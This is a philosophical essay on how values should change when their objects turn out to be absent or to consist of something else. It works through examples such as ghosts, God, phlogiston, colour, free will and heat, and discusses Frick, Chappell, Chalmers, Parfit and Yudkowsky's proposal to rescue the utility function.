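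So whether the value is frustrated or cancelled makes no difference to what a villager who is certain should do. On all four versions, leaving food at the graves wastes it. The distinction still matters for other questions, such as how well the villager's life has gone. Chappell suggests that a utilitarian who measures welfare by desires should count fulfilled desires as good, frustrated ones as bad and cancelled ones as neither. By that measure, a frustrated desire makes the villager's life go worse, even if nobody could have prevented the frustration.

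But unlike the farmer, the second villager still has a term for the happiness of ghosts in their utility function, and that term would matter again if a ghost appeared.

### If someone could make a ghost

The constant drops out only because no act affects whether ghosts exist. Suppose someone could make a being that fits the villager's description of a ghost. Making it would involve a loss of 5, and the being would have a happiness of 10.

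The total version favours making the being, since 10 − 5 = 5 is better than 0. The existence-demanding version favours it if the bonus for a happy ghost existing is greater than 5. With the average version, the result depends on the number we assigned to worlds without ghosts, which we were free to choose earlier. If that number was 0, making the being raises the score by 10, which outweighs the loss of 5, but if it was 7, the score rises by only 3, which doesn't.

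The conditional version gives no reason to make the being. It ranks worlds with ghosts against each other but not against worlds without ghosts, so the villager would give up 5 and gain nothing by making it. But if someone else makes the being, the villager has a reason to care for it from then on.

People have similar intuitions about having children. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be happy. Frick compares this with promises. We have a reason to keep a promise once we have made it, but no reason to make promises just so we can keep them.

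Frick argues for the second half of the view roughly as follows. A person's happiness matters because the person matters. The person matters because of properties they have, such as being able to have reasons and choose ends. Only someone who exists has properties. So if someone never exists, their lack of happiness is no cause for moral concern. The second villager could reason the same way about ghosts: "I cared about their happiness because I cared about them."

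This reasoning supports the conditional version against the total one, but it also seems to justify a bad choice. Suppose the being would have a happiness of −10, and someone offers the villager a payment worth 1 to create it. The total version gives −10 + 1 = −9, so the villager should refuse. The conditional version doesn't compare a world containing this miserable ghost with a world containing no ghosts, so the payment decides, and the villager should accept. A person who cares about ghosts would surely not want to create a miserable one for such a payment.

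To avoid this result, Frick introduces what he calls normative standards. A standard applies to an outcome only if the being it concerns exists in that outcome. If the outcome fails the standard, we have a reason to avoid it, but passing gives us no reason to bring it about. For the villager, a world with a miserable ghost would fail the standard, a world with a happy ghost would pass, and the standard would not apply to a world with no ghost.

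Frick (2020) published the argument in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, and Chappell criticises it in *Against Conditional Beneficence*. Frick accepts that we can have a reason not to create a miserable person because of how their life would be for them, even though they don't exist now. Chappell asks why we can't have a reason to create a happy person on the same basis. He thinks Frick assumes the difference instead of arguing for it.

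Chappell also points out that aiming for "if there is a ghost, it is happy" is logically the same as aiming to avoid there being a ghost that isn't happy, so the aim is purely negative. A happy ghost is no better than no ghost, just as a kept promise, on this view, is no better than no promise. Chappell finds this attitude towards people appalling, since it implies that their lives can make the world worse but never better. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also critically examine Frick's account, although they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

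This rests on an old disagreement about whether existing can be better for someone than not existing. *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (Nebel 2019) describes the two main answers and gives reasons to be dissatisfied with both. On the first, a good life is better for a person than never existing, and a bad life is worse. On the second, existence can't be better or worse for anyone. A villager who accepts the first answer could see creating the happy being as a favour to it, which fits the total version.

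McDaniel and Bradley's theory doesn't by itself settle whether to make the being, because it leaves open how a satisfied desire compares with a cancelled one. One suggestion in the discussion of Chappell's 2008 post is that a person with a conditional desire would prefer it to be satisfied rather than cancelled. The villager would then have some reason to make the happy being. This is plausible for some desires but not for others. For example, I may want ice cream later if I still feel like it, without hoping that I will still feel like it.

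The villager probably never considered any of this. While everyone believed the graveyard was full, nothing the villager did would have shown which version they held, and they may have held none of them.

### When some doubt remains

So far the villager has been certain that there are no ghosts. A villager with some doubt is in much the same position as the doubting farmer, who had reason to leave food until the probability of ghosts fell below a quarter. Suppose an offering costs 1 and would be worth 100 to the villager if ghosts exist, because of how happy it would make them. If *q* is again the probability that ghosts exist, and *c* the score for a world without them, the offering beats doing nothing by:

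q × 100 + (1 − q) × (c − c) − 1 = 100q − 1

The *c* cancels out because an offering doesn't affect whether there are ghosts, so the offering is worth making whenever *q* is above 0.01. At 0.02 the villager gains 1 on average by leaving food, and at 0.005 the villager loses 0.5. The existence-demanding version gives the same answer if the offering makes the ghosts happy and the bonus is 100. The conditional version does too, if the villager weights the difference an offering makes to ghosts by the probability that there are any. A discovery that makes ghosts very unlikely therefore weakens the value's influence on the villager's choices but does not remove it.

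The calculation assumes that the value depends on whether ghosts exist, not on how likely the villager thinks this is. Some attitudes do seem to depend on likelihood. Lennertz (2021) discusses the intention to go to a baseball game if it is *likely* that a certain pitcher will play, and argues that this looks different from an ordinary conditional attitude. Similarly, a villager could be willing to honour the ghosts only if they probably exist, and would then stop as soon as *q* fell below a half, whatever was at stake. But this would be an odd way to care about ghosts for their own sake, since a real ghost's happiness doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks it is to exist.

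The threshold of 0.01 also depends on the value of 100 placed on an offering. If the villager valued it at a million instead, even a probability of one in 500,000 would justify leaving food. The calculation therefore calls for some caution. If we take such small probabilities seriously, we also have to consider other unlikely possibilities, such as ghosts who find the smell of food unbearable. If the villager gives these ghosts a probability of *r*, and an offering would harm them as much as it would benefit the others, its advantage falls to 100(*q* − *r*) − 1. With *q* at 0.02 and *r* at 0.015, this is negative, so the villager should keep the food.

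### Ranking God's displeasure above everything else

The calculations with ghosts all assume that the villager would trade some ghostly happiness for enough food. Some people describe their religion in a way that rules out such trades. A woman might care above all about not displeasing God, and consider other things, such as her family's comfort, only when choosing between acts that are equally good in that respect. Her values would then have two tiers, and no gain in the lower tier, however large, could make up for any loss in the upper one.

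The lower tier would hardly ever affect her choice, because two acts will almost never carry exactly the same risk of displeasing God. If one carries a risk of 0.5000 and the other a risk of 0.5001, she must choose the first, even if the second would save her whole village from hunger. Unless God also cares about the village, she will behave almost exactly like someone who doesn't care about it.

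Suppose she becomes completely certain that God does not exist. Every act now carries zero risk, so all acts tie in the upper tier and the lower tier decides between them. Her family's comfort, which used to matter only when there was a tie, now determines everything she does. The change was less drastic for the second villager, whose other values kept the same weight when the ghosts dropped out of the calculations.

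But suppose she keeps a little doubt and gives God's existence a probability of one in a billion. If the two acts carry risks of 0.5000 and 0.5001 given that God exists, her overall risks are now a billionth of those figures. She must still choose the first act, because multiplying both risks by the same positive number, however small, can't change their order. The upper tier therefore governs her as it did when she was devout, with no threshold like the villager's 0.01. Her way of life changes only if the probability reaches zero, and a careful reasoner might never let it get there, since no ordinary evidence could rule God out completely.

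Standard utility theory excludes preferences of this kind. One of its assumptions, continuity, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they will accept some small enough risk of C for the chance of getting A instead of B. If A is a good harvest, B is an ordinary harvest and C is God's displeasure, the woman will not accept any risk of C, so we can't represent her preferences by assigning a single number to each outcome, as the expected-utility formula requires.

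It is doubtful that anyone has such a ranking. Devout people often seek comfort or company in ways they believe God forbids, which should be impossible if avoiding God's displeasure always came first. It seems more likely that God's displeasure is one very heavy term in a sum. If avoiding it counts for a million and the effort of an act of worship counts for 1 against, the worship stops being worthwhile when the chance that it makes the difference falls below one in a million. Her other values were already in the sum, which fits Pärnpuu's example of the Christian who may go on helping the poor after she loses her faith. But someone who thinks that helping the poor is right only because God commands it would still have to find another reason to do it.

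## Objects made of parts and objects that are absent

A woman who loses her faith comes to think that God does not exist. When the coin-collecting robot was upgraded, it learned instead that coins are not among the basic constituents of the world. There are still coins under the sofa, each made of particles that the new model describes. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, the valued thing is missing from the new model's list of what exists.

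Yudkowsky's *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008) finds this confusion in a poem by Keats, who complained that "cold philosophy" would empty the air of ghosts and the mines of gnomes, and unweave the rainbow. The gnomes never existed, but the rainbow is still there after someone explains it as sunlight passing through raindrops.

Similarly, Yudkowsky's *Reductive Reference* (2008) distinguishes the statement that there are no hands over and above the particles from the statement that nobody has hands. It compares a word like "snow" to a promissory note. We use the word without knowing exactly which arrangements of particles count as snow, trusting that some pattern explains why we call some things snow and not others. The note can turn out to be worthless because there is no pattern for the word to pick out, because the supposed characteristics of the thing it names contradict each other,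 or because that thing is possible but doesn't exist. "Snow" and "hand" have none of these faults, whatever particles turn out to consist of.

### Losing God and losing everyday objects

After Wei Dai published the story of the robot in 2012, commenters disagreed about which discovery is worse for someone's values.

Dai thought that losing God was a mild crisis, if it was one at all. A believer's model of the world contains gods, the self, other people and "dumb matter", and losing God only sets the number of gods to zero. A model made only of particles differs from the old one much more. In everyday thinking, we treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, but a list of particles with their positions and velocities contains neither people nor such labels.

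One commenter thought that Dai had this backwards. If a thing is real, we can in principle describe it in the new model's terms and go on valuing it under that description. If it isn't real, there is nothing to describe, as when someone realises that there is no God. The commenter added that people do cope with this.

The argument relies on what Yudkowsky calls the Great Reductionist Thesis, which he had set out earlier that month in *Mixed Reference* (2012). It holds that we can eventually express anything meaningful by combining references to the physical world with references to logic or mathematics. His example is a table with a pile of two apples and a pile of three, where the product of the two numbers is six. The six isn't a physical thing on the table, which has only five apples on it. But the claim that the product is six isn't pure mathematics, because eating an apple would make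 it false. To get six, we have to pick out physical objects, count them and then multiply.

We can put the commenter's idea in terms of the robot. Suppose that *m* is a rule that takes a complete physical state *x* and gives a description of it in everyday terms, such as "seven coins in the house". The robot can then score physical states with a new utility function:

U_new(x) = U_old(m(x))

It translates the particles back into coins and scores the result as before. It crashed because nobody had supplied *m*.

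Dai asked in reply whether anyone had ever carried out such a reduction. What exactly has to be true of the particles for there to be apples on the table? Does an apple-shaped piece of marble count, or an apple in virtual reality? It usually doesn't matter what we call such a thing, but if the word is "pain", and pain is a term in someone's utility function, a different answer can lead to a different choice. Another participant asked for real cases where this causes trouble. The examples given in reply were the questions of when a fetus or a baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can.

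The commenter conceded that nobody has fully reduced any concept of this kind to fundamental physics, but said that partial reductions exist and complete ones may be possible. We might find them by working out what we are trying to compute when we reason about morality. Yudkowsky had imagined creatures who argue about which heaps of pebbles are correct, and an outsider could work out that they are really arguing about prime numbers. Dai answered that only one well-behaved system is close to what those creatures are doing, whereas human moral reasoning may be close to several or to none.

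For now, according to Dai, people avoid the problem by keeping their everyday model and using physics only for particular calculations. Dai considers this rather clever, since nobody has to decide which movements of particles are pains. But it may stop working if there are ever many copies of the same person, or minds that merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

I think Dai and the commenter disagree partly because they measure severity differently. Dai is right that removing God changes little in the world model. But a small change to a model can remove everything someone cared about. A believer who wanted only to please God would then have no reason to prefer one act to another.

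The commenter is right that a real object gives *m* something to describe, but that doesn't mean anyone knows what *m* is or that there is only one candidate. Two versions of *m*, both compatible with all the physics, could agree about every human pain but disagree about whether a lobster's reactions count as pain. For an absent object, *m* is easier to write, because it gives the number of gods as zero. As with the second villager's ghosts, the term for God then makes no difference to any decision, unless someone could bring a god into existence. The believer's difficulty is deciding whether to leave the term that way.

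### What "phlogiston" referred to

So far we have assumed that we can tell which objects are absent. Suppose the second villager discovers that the moaning in the graveyard that everyone had attributed to ghosts comes from wind in a hollow tree. Has the villager learned that there are no ghosts, or that ghosts are wind? The answer depends on what the word "ghost" refers to, and studying the tree more closely won't settle that.

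Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009), in *Against Arguments from Reference*, describe two main kinds of theory about this:

- On a *descriptivist* theory, speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever fits that description uniquely or best. If nothing fits or comes close, it refers to nothing.
- On a *causal-historical* theory, someone introduces a word for a particular thing, and other speakers pick the word up from them and from each other. It continues to refer to that thing even if the thing doesn't fit the speakers' description at all.

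The philosopher Saul Kripke supported the causal-historical view with a story about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. Suppose most people believe only that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but he actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. On a simple descriptivist theory, people who say "Gödel" are talking about Schmidt, since he fits their description. Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

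The two theories can imply different conclusions about a failed scientific idea. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which it releases into the air. They thought that a candle under a jar goes out because the air in the jar can't absorb any more phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier later showed that burning things take in oxygen from the air.

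On a descriptivist theory, phlogiston does not exist, because burning things don't release any substance of the kind that chemists described. This verdict depends on how closely a substance must fit the description. A burning metal loses electrons to the oxygen, and a very lenient descriptivist might count those electrons as phlogiston. But electrons don't pass into the surrounding air and eventually saturate it, as phlogiston was supposed to.

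On a causal-historical theory, what "phlogiston" refers to depends on what the chemists were dealing with when they introduced the word. If they meant it for whatever was responsible for the fires in front of them, it may have referred to oxygen all along, and they were wrong to think that it left the burning object instead of entering it. But a fire also needs fuel, so the word could equally have referred to something in the wood. Joseph Priestley's use of the word is a further problem for the oxygen interpretation. In 1774 he produced a gas in which candles burned brilliantly, and he named it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it had no phlogiston in it. The gas was oxygen, so if "phlogiston" meant oxygen, his name for the gas meant air without oxygen.

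A chemist might have a lifelong ambition to see a jar of pure phlogiston for its own sake. If "phlogiston" refers to nothing, nobody can fulfil the ambition. If it refers to oxygen, Priestley could have fulfilled it by showing the chemist the oxygen he called "dephlogisticated air", but I doubt that the chemist would be satisfied. Similarly, even if a theory of reference implied that the villagers' word "ghosts" referred to the wind, the second villager would have no obvious reason to start caring about the wind, which can't be happy.

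### Whether a theory of reference can settle the matter

Philosophers have also used theories of reference to argue about the mind. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland and, in the 1980s, Stephen Stich argued that there are no beliefs or desires, which would mean that neither villager ever wanted anything. They treated "belief" and "desire" as terms in a folk theory of the mind and argued that this theory is so badly wrong that the terms refer to nothing.

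William Lycan replied that this follows only on a descriptivist theory. He was willing to give up much of our common-sense view of beliefs and still hold that we had been talking about beliefs all along, but had been wrong about them. Philosophers have similarly disputed whether races exist and whether "mass" referred to the same thing before and after Einstein.

Stich later joined Mallon and colleagues in arguing that such disputes can't be settled this way. Philosophers usually choose between theories of reference by consulting their intuitions about cases like Gödel's. But when the researchers gave several versions of the case, all in English, to American students and students in Hong Kong, most of the Americans gave the causal-historical answer, while most of the Hong Kong students gave the descriptivist one. Students within each group also disagreed a lot, with up to 45% of the Americans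 giving the descriptivist answer.

If intuitions really do vary like this, Mallon and colleagues see three possible responses:

- We could give up looking for a general theory of reference, in which case we can't use one to show that beliefs exist or don't.
- We could choose a theory because we like its consequences. A philosopher who adopts a causal-historical theory in order to keep beliefs can't then use the theory as independent evidence for them.
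- We could say that words refer differently for people with different intuitions. One person could then truly say "beliefs exist" while another truly says "beliefs do not exist", without any contradiction, just as "it's noon" can be true in New York and false in Paris.

If the last response is right, we would often have no idea whether two people disagreed or were talking past each other, because nobody knows everyone's intuitions about all the relevant cases. Mallon and colleagues find this absurd, so they argue that philosophers should stop using theories of reference to draw conclusions about what exists.

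The experimental evidence is limited. Mallon and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They tested personal names, and people may respond differently to words for substances like phlogiston. *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, 2012) argues that the Gödel case doesn't really bear on the dispute between the two theories, and that testing them would require quite different data.

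But we can see the difficulty for values without a survey. Two villagers could agree that the wind in the tree makes the moaning, and one could still say that ghosts are wind while the other says that there are no ghosts. We might use a theory of reference to work out which of them is using the word correctly, but the second villager couldn't use it to work out whether what they cared about is still there.

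### Perfect and imperfect redness

Saying that a thing either exists or doesn't sometimes seems too simple. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, the philosopher David Chalmers develops a way of saying that something exists partly as we conceived it. His main example is colour. A red apple looks as if it has a simple quality, which Chalmers calls *perfect redness*, that is spread over its surface and belongs to the apple itself. Physicists studying the apple find only a surface that reflects some kinds of light more than others.

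To test whether the apple could also have perfect redness, Chalmers imagines two communities whose visual systems differ, so that the same apple normally looks red to one and green to the other. If both communities see it correctly, it is both perfectly red and perfectly green, and we could repeat the argument with other communities until the apple had every perfect colour. If only one community sees it correctly, we need a reason to favour that community, even though both visual systems work equally well. We would also have little reason to think that our community is the one that does. Chalmers concludes that it is most reasonable to think that neither community sees the apple correctly by this standard, and that nothing is perfectly red.

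It would be odd to infer that apples aren't red, since we rightly distinguish a red wall from a white wall under a red lamp. Chalmers therefore says that the apple has *imperfect redness*, a property that "matches" perfect redness because it plays roughly the same role, above all that of normally causing experiences of red. By this ordinary standard, it is correct to see the red wall as red but a mistake to see the white wall that way.

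Chalmers doesn't think there is a precise definition of how good a match has to be. He considers a person with a very strict standard who learns about light and surfaces and then rejects every experience of colour as an illusion. He isn't sure whether this person would be less rational than the rest of us.

In some cases, nothing matches at all. A pain in the ankle seems to be a quality of the ankle itself, but it also seems that the pain couldn't be there without anyone feeling it. Chalmers suspects that no property could meet both conditions. Tissue damage is in the ankle but can go unfelt, and the property of causing a painful experience depends on more than what the ankle is like. This doesn't make pain unreal in the sense that concerned Dai, because people still have the painful experiences.

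Goodness may be more like colour. Perfectly good things would be good objectively, and their goodness would motivate people by itself. Chalmers thinks it arguable that nothing is good in this way, but that other properties, such as a tendency to produce certain responses in us, come close enough.

Chalmers designed this account for perception, and he doubts that it applies easily to concepts such as "duck", where we don't seem to have separate perfect and imperfect standards. Applying it to ghosts or gods goes beyond what he claims. Still, the account helps explain why phlogiston is a harder case than ghosts. Oxygen plays part of phlogiston's role, since ordinary fires depend on it, but it combines with the burning material instead of leaving it. The wind makes the noises that the villagers attributed to ghosts, but it doesn't have the feelings that the second villager cared about.

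### Free will

People disagree about whether free will is absent or only different from what they had imagined. On one common picture, nothing outside the self causes a free choice, and the person could have chosen differently even if everything else in the world had been the same. This is hard to reconcile with the view that brains are physical systems that obey the same laws as everything else. Some people conclude that free will doesn't exist, while others say that it does but consists in something like weighing reasons and acting on them without being forced.

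Theories of reference disagree about free will in a similar way. If "free will" refers only to something that fits the common picture, it probably refers to nothing. If it refers to whatever happens in the cases we call acting freely, such as signing a contract without being threatened, it refers to a brain process that certainly occurs. In Chalmers's terms, we might lack perfect freedom but have an imperfect kind.

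Yudkowsky takes the second side in *Mixed Reference*. He agrees that a theory with physics, logic and "choices" as three separate ingredients is unfinished. But he warns against deleting the choices, which would leave us picturing people as slaves pushed around by physics from outside. A person's deliberation is part of the physics, so explaining how it works doesn't remove it, any more than explaining the rainbow removes the colours from the sky.

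This is a good reply to someone who thinks that physics makes deliberation pointless, but it doesn't preserve everything people have valued about free will. A mother may want her daughter to choose her own career freely. If she means that nobody should bully or deceive her daughter, she can still want that after learning how brains work. But a judge may believe that criminals deserve to suffer only because they could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. If they couldn't have, the judge loses that reason for punishing them, even if we still call their choices free.

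## The proposal to rescue the utility function

The mother and the judge learn the same facts about the brain, but neither can infer from those facts how to feel about choices from then on. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y the way we felt about X. If we valued people's happiness before we knew anything about neurons, we should go on valuing it after learning that it consists of neurons firing.

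The rule is a norm, not a description of what people do. Someone who hears about the neurons and stops caring about happiness is not a counterexample to it, just as a liar is not a counterexample to the rule against lying. The rule is also only a default that other considerations can override, but the person who wants to change what we value has to supply them.

### The comparison with astronomy

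Yudkowsky models the name on "saving the phenomena", the principle that a new scientific theory must still reproduce the old observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set each day. A new theory may make surprising predictions about things nobody has observed, but we expect the sky to stay the same colour. Readers of the forum LessWrong summarise this with a slogan from the novelist Greg Egan, "It all adds up to normality", and they apply a weaker version of it to ethics, in which a moral theory should generally end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies.

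Historically, the phrase had a more modest meaning. Massimi explains in *From Duhem to van Fraassen* that the historian and physicist Pierre Duhem traced it back to Plato. Astronomers in that tradition sought hypotheses that fitted the appearances, not a true description of nature. Yudkowsky, by contrast, takes the new theory to be true and asks what should happen to our values once we accept it.

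The success of the principle in astronomy is not much evidence for the moral rule. We would reject a theory that predicted the Sun would careen across the sky, but we have no reason to reject a theory of heat just because it leaves us unable to care about warmth. Otherwise a believer could prove that God exists by pointing out that morality would make no sense without him. So in ethics we have to treat the physics as fixed and adjust our feelings to it.

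### Valuing warmth

In Yudkowsky's main example, which is deliberately artificial, people have warmth as a terminal value. They want the world outside to be warm, not just to feel warm inside a coat.

Scientists then suggest that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the energy of particles moving and colliding in all directions. One person tries to imagine this and rejects the idea because the imagined particles, however fast they move, give no sense of warmth. The scientists later prove the idea correct.

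The person could now despair, believing that there is no heat, only particles without any temperature that create an illusion of heat in our nerves. Or the person could conclude that valuable things can have parts, and that heat has turned out to have them. The water in the bath is still warm, and its moving particles are real heat, not a substitute for it. Yudkowsky calls this second reaction rescuing the utility function.

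Yudkowsky also explains why the person felt nothing when imagining the particles. Our emotions respond automatically to the picture of the world we have from birth, in which warmth is a simple quality, but not to a picture learned from physics. The missing feeling is therefore evidence about our imagination, not about heat. Since we can't change how our emotions respond, he recommends making a habit of imagining warmth whenever we imagine fast-moving particles.

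This would be self-deception if the motion merely accompanied heat. In *Heat vs. Motion*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky discusses the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who worked out the principle of the most efficient possible heat engine in 1824 while believing that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had told Carnot that wherever there is heat, there is motion. This could mean either that a law of nature makes caloric appear wherever things move quickly, or that heat and motion are one thing for which he had two concepts, just as the morning star and the evening star are one planet. He couldn't have found out which by examining the concepts. People likewise had to look at the sky to learn that the two stars were one planet.

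We now know enough to see how motion could be heat. When fast particles bump into slow ones, they pass on some of their speed, and this is heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one. When the molecules in an ice cube shake hard enough to break the bonds between them, the ice melts. We don't need a separate heat fluid to explain any of this. A sock is an even easier case, because we can see that the woven threads are the sock.

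The robot lacked a translation from particles to everyday terms, but for heat that translation is easy to write. In a simple gas, for example, the temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. If the person gave a warm summer a value of 10 and a cold winter a value of 2, the rescue gives those numbers to the corresponding arrangements of particles, so the person still prefers the summer.

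The relation between mind and brain is much harder to follow. Yudkowsky thinks the rule applies there too, even where nobody yet knows how the reduction will go. Accepting this takes more trust than it does for heat, because Dai's question of whether there is only one acceptable translation is still open.

### The value judgment in "there is really no heat"

Yudkowsky argues that someone who says in despair, "There is really no such thing as heat!" is doing more than reporting a discovery. The discovery is that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe. The person is also claiming that only basic heat could be valuable, or that we shouldn't have any warm feelings about a universe without it. Those are claims about what to value, and no experiment on gases could establish them.

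Mark Johnston, a philosopher who writes on personal identity, defends the everyday world in a similar way. Johnston (1992) argues in *Reasons and reductionism* that even if this world's boundaries follow our practical concerns instead of the deepest divisions in nature, that doesn't make it an illusion.

But "the particles are heat, so keep your warm feelings" is a value judgment too, as Yudkowsky accepts. He objects to the despairing judgment because he thinks it is strange to demand that our built-in picture of the world match the lowest level of physics. A match was never likely, so anyone who insists on one is bound to be disappointed.

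In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit defends a more careful argument related to this demand. Johnston calls it an Argument from Below: if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter. Suppose brain damage has left someone permanently unconscious, though their heart still beats. Their being alive just consists in the working of their heart and other organs. Parfit says that if we think the working of these organs doesn't matter in itself, we should conclude that it doesn't matter that the person is still alive. Johnston argues in the opposite direction, "from above": if being alive matters, the heartbeat matters too, because it is part of what being alive consists in.

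Yudkowsky's rule also works from above, starting with the value of warmth and extending it to the jostling particles. Someone who argued from below would start with the particles, decide that they don't matter in themselves, and stop valuing warmth.

Johnston objects that if all facts consist in facts about particles, the Argument from Below implies that nothing matters at all. Parfit replies that his argument concerns a closer relation. If we know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that there is a copse there, we have only learned what to call the trees. But we couldn't work out everything relevant about a person just from knowing how their particles move and understanding our own concepts. His argument would presumably not apply to warmth either, since it took physics to find out what heat is.

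This protects warmth less well than it seems to. According to *Heat vs. Motion*, a physicist like Richard Feynman, who could derive the equations for heat from those for motion, would find it absurd to imagine one without the other. The better we understand a reduction, the more it resembles the case of the trees and the copse, and it would be odd if warmth mattered less to people who knew more physics.

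Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, points out that arguments from below can be reversed. Suppose that pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, and that another type differed only in having a fatty coating. Although the coating seems trivial in itself, we would surely conclude that it matters which fibres are firing, because only one type produces pain.

Arguing from above is more convincing about pain, and arguing from below is at least as convincing about the unconscious patient. This fits a default rule, under which the feeling carries over to the parts unless a close look at them gives us a reason to reconsider. Parfit also applies his argument to free will. If a free choice is just one that has certain causes and not others, and we think this difference couldn't make anyone deserve punishment, then whether a choice was free can't matter for punishment.

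### Three agents

To argue for the rule itself, Yudkowsky compares three agents that know what heat consists of:

- The *confused* agent still has warm feelings but doesn't know what to do with them. It knows that it is confused and wants to resolve the tension.
- The *indifferent* agent has erased every feeling about warmth. It doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to.
- The *rescuing* agent feels about disordered kinetic energy the way people used to feel about warmth.

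The indifferent agent and the rescuing agent are both reflectively consistent, which means that neither wants to change its values when it thinks about them. The confused agent could become either one, and its wish to be consistent doesn't help it choose.

Arguments for warmth won't persuade the indifferent agent, just as arguments for filling the universe with paperclips wouldn't persuade most of us. But this gives the confused agent no reason to become indifferent, because arguments for throwing warmth away won't persuade the rescuing agent either. Yudkowsky therefore addresses only the confused agent, and appeals to its intuitions rather than to a principle it would have to accept beforehand. He suggests that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere isn't very sensible.

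An agent whose utility function is zero everywhere would have no reason to do anything. But erasing warmth would remove only one of the things the agent values, and it could still care about its friends and its dinner. The whole function becomes zero only if the agent gives up warmth *because* warmth has parts, and then applies the same reasoning to friends and dinners, which also have parts. The prospect of a zero function is therefore a strong objection to the principle that only basic things are valuable, but not to an agent losing interest in warmth for some other reason.

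Human beings can't fully become either of the consistent agents, because we can't rewrite our emotions. Someone who accepts the despairing view remains a confused agent who regards indifference as the ideal. That person still enjoys a warm day and may, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "snap out of it". Yudkowsky considers this lucky, but it is lucky only if indifference is the mistake, since a person who takes rescue as the ideal can also be talked out of it.

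### Whether the argument is circular

The rule is about what we *should* feel, and "should" may itself need rescuing. Many people who think about it are drawn to the view that some acts have a basic property of rightness, which would compel any sufficiently intelligent being that knew about it to perform them. If there is no such property, "should" is in the same position as "heat", and we would be using the rule to justify keeping a word that we need to state the rule.

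The term "utility function" has a similar problem. Psychologists can show that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). Our usual response is already a kind of rescue, since we look for reasonably coherent preferences close to the ones these people have instead of concluding that they want nothing.

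Yudkowsky replies that the argument starts from the everyday "should" that people have before they adopt any theory of it. A hunter-gatherer who has never discussed the foundations of ethics can feel that an act is right without any view about what rightness must consist of. The confused agent can use this unexamined notion to judge that clarifying "should" is better than discarding it. Once the agent has a clearer notion, it was better not to give up by that standard too. Yudkowsky says that we could call this circular, but could equally call it self-consistent.

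He favours the clearer notion of extrapolated volition, roughly what we would want if we knew all the facts. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* likewise presents this theory as an attempt to rescue the notion of one thing being better than another.

Self-consistency is weak support here, because indifference is self-consistent too. An agent that had discarded "should" wouldn't think that it should have kept it. The reply has to rest instead on the starting point, and it is fairly good there, because people who revise their standards have to begin with the ones they have. An opponent who says that we should stop believing in "should" relies on the notion too. But this shows only that nobody can coherently recommend giving up the notion, not that it refers to anything.

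### As if you had always known it

Yudkowsky also offers a test for whether a rescue has gone well. The test is to ask what you would have ended up thinking if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested that you should panic about it.

A child who learns early that heat is the jostling of particles will still enjoy sitting by the fire. The child will probably grow up valuing warmth and thinking of it as kinetic energy, without feeling any loss. This suggests that the despairing person was upset at losing a picture of heat rather than heat itself. Yudkowsky describes the aim of the rescue as reducing the tension between our feelings and reality with as little added complication as possible.

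Free will is harder, because people may find physical laws difficult to reconcile with their sense of freedom even if nobody tells them to worry. He still thinks that a good account of moral responsibility should resemble what someone who grew up with those laws would take for granted. This helps us recognise a good account but doesn't tell us how to find one.

The test works well for warmth partly because children like being warm no matter what they learn about physics. It is less clear that passing the test is enough when a different upbringing would have changed the feelings.

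### The heat of chili and the heat of fire

The rule is also harder to apply when one concept turns out to cover two things. Suppose people valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper as the same thing, warmth. They then discover that the fire's heat is kinetic energy, while a chili at room temperature has no more of this energy than a cucumber does. The chili feels hot because it contains a chemical that acts on some of the same nerve endings as heat.

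By default, both physical kinds of warmth inherit the value. But after the discovery, someone who thought they were enjoying one thing in two places may decide that only the fire was ever really warm. Yudkowsky allows for both outcomes and says that in such a case it isn't obvious which of the physical things should inherit the value.

These people wanted the world to be warm and not just to feel warm, so a rescue that attached the value to the effect chili and fire both have on the nerves would replace what they wanted with a sensation. Keeping both kinds of heat and dropping the chili each preserve more of the original value, but they lead to different choices. Someone deciding between planting chilies and gathering firewood can't use the rule to choose, because it doesn't specify how much of the old value each kind should get.

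### When there are no parts

In the case of chili and fire there are too many candidates to inherit the value, but for the second villager there are none, because ghosts didn't turn out to consist of anything. The rule applies when X turns out to consist of Y, so taken literally it doesn't cover the villager's case.

Yudkowsky sometimes describes the idea more broadly, writing that when our built-in picture of the world is wrong, we should map the emotion onto reality as best we can. For example, if we feel that the Sun goes round the Earth and then learn otherwise, we should transfer our feelings to the enormous fusion reactor in the sky instead of saying that there is no Sun. So a value can survive a serious error about its object, although in this example the object does exist.

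Could the villager borrow the arguments for rescuing warmth anyway? Most of them no longer work:

- The person who valued warmth still has warmth. If the villager started caring about the wind in the hollow tree, the wind really would be a consolation prize.
- It is unreasonable to demand that heat be basic to physics, but the villager never demanded that ghosts be basic. Ghosts with parts would have done perfectly well.
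- A villager who gives up on the ghosts still cares about the harvest and the neighbours, so their utility function is nowhere near zero everywhere.
- A villager who had always known that there are no ghosts would probably never have wanted them to be happy.

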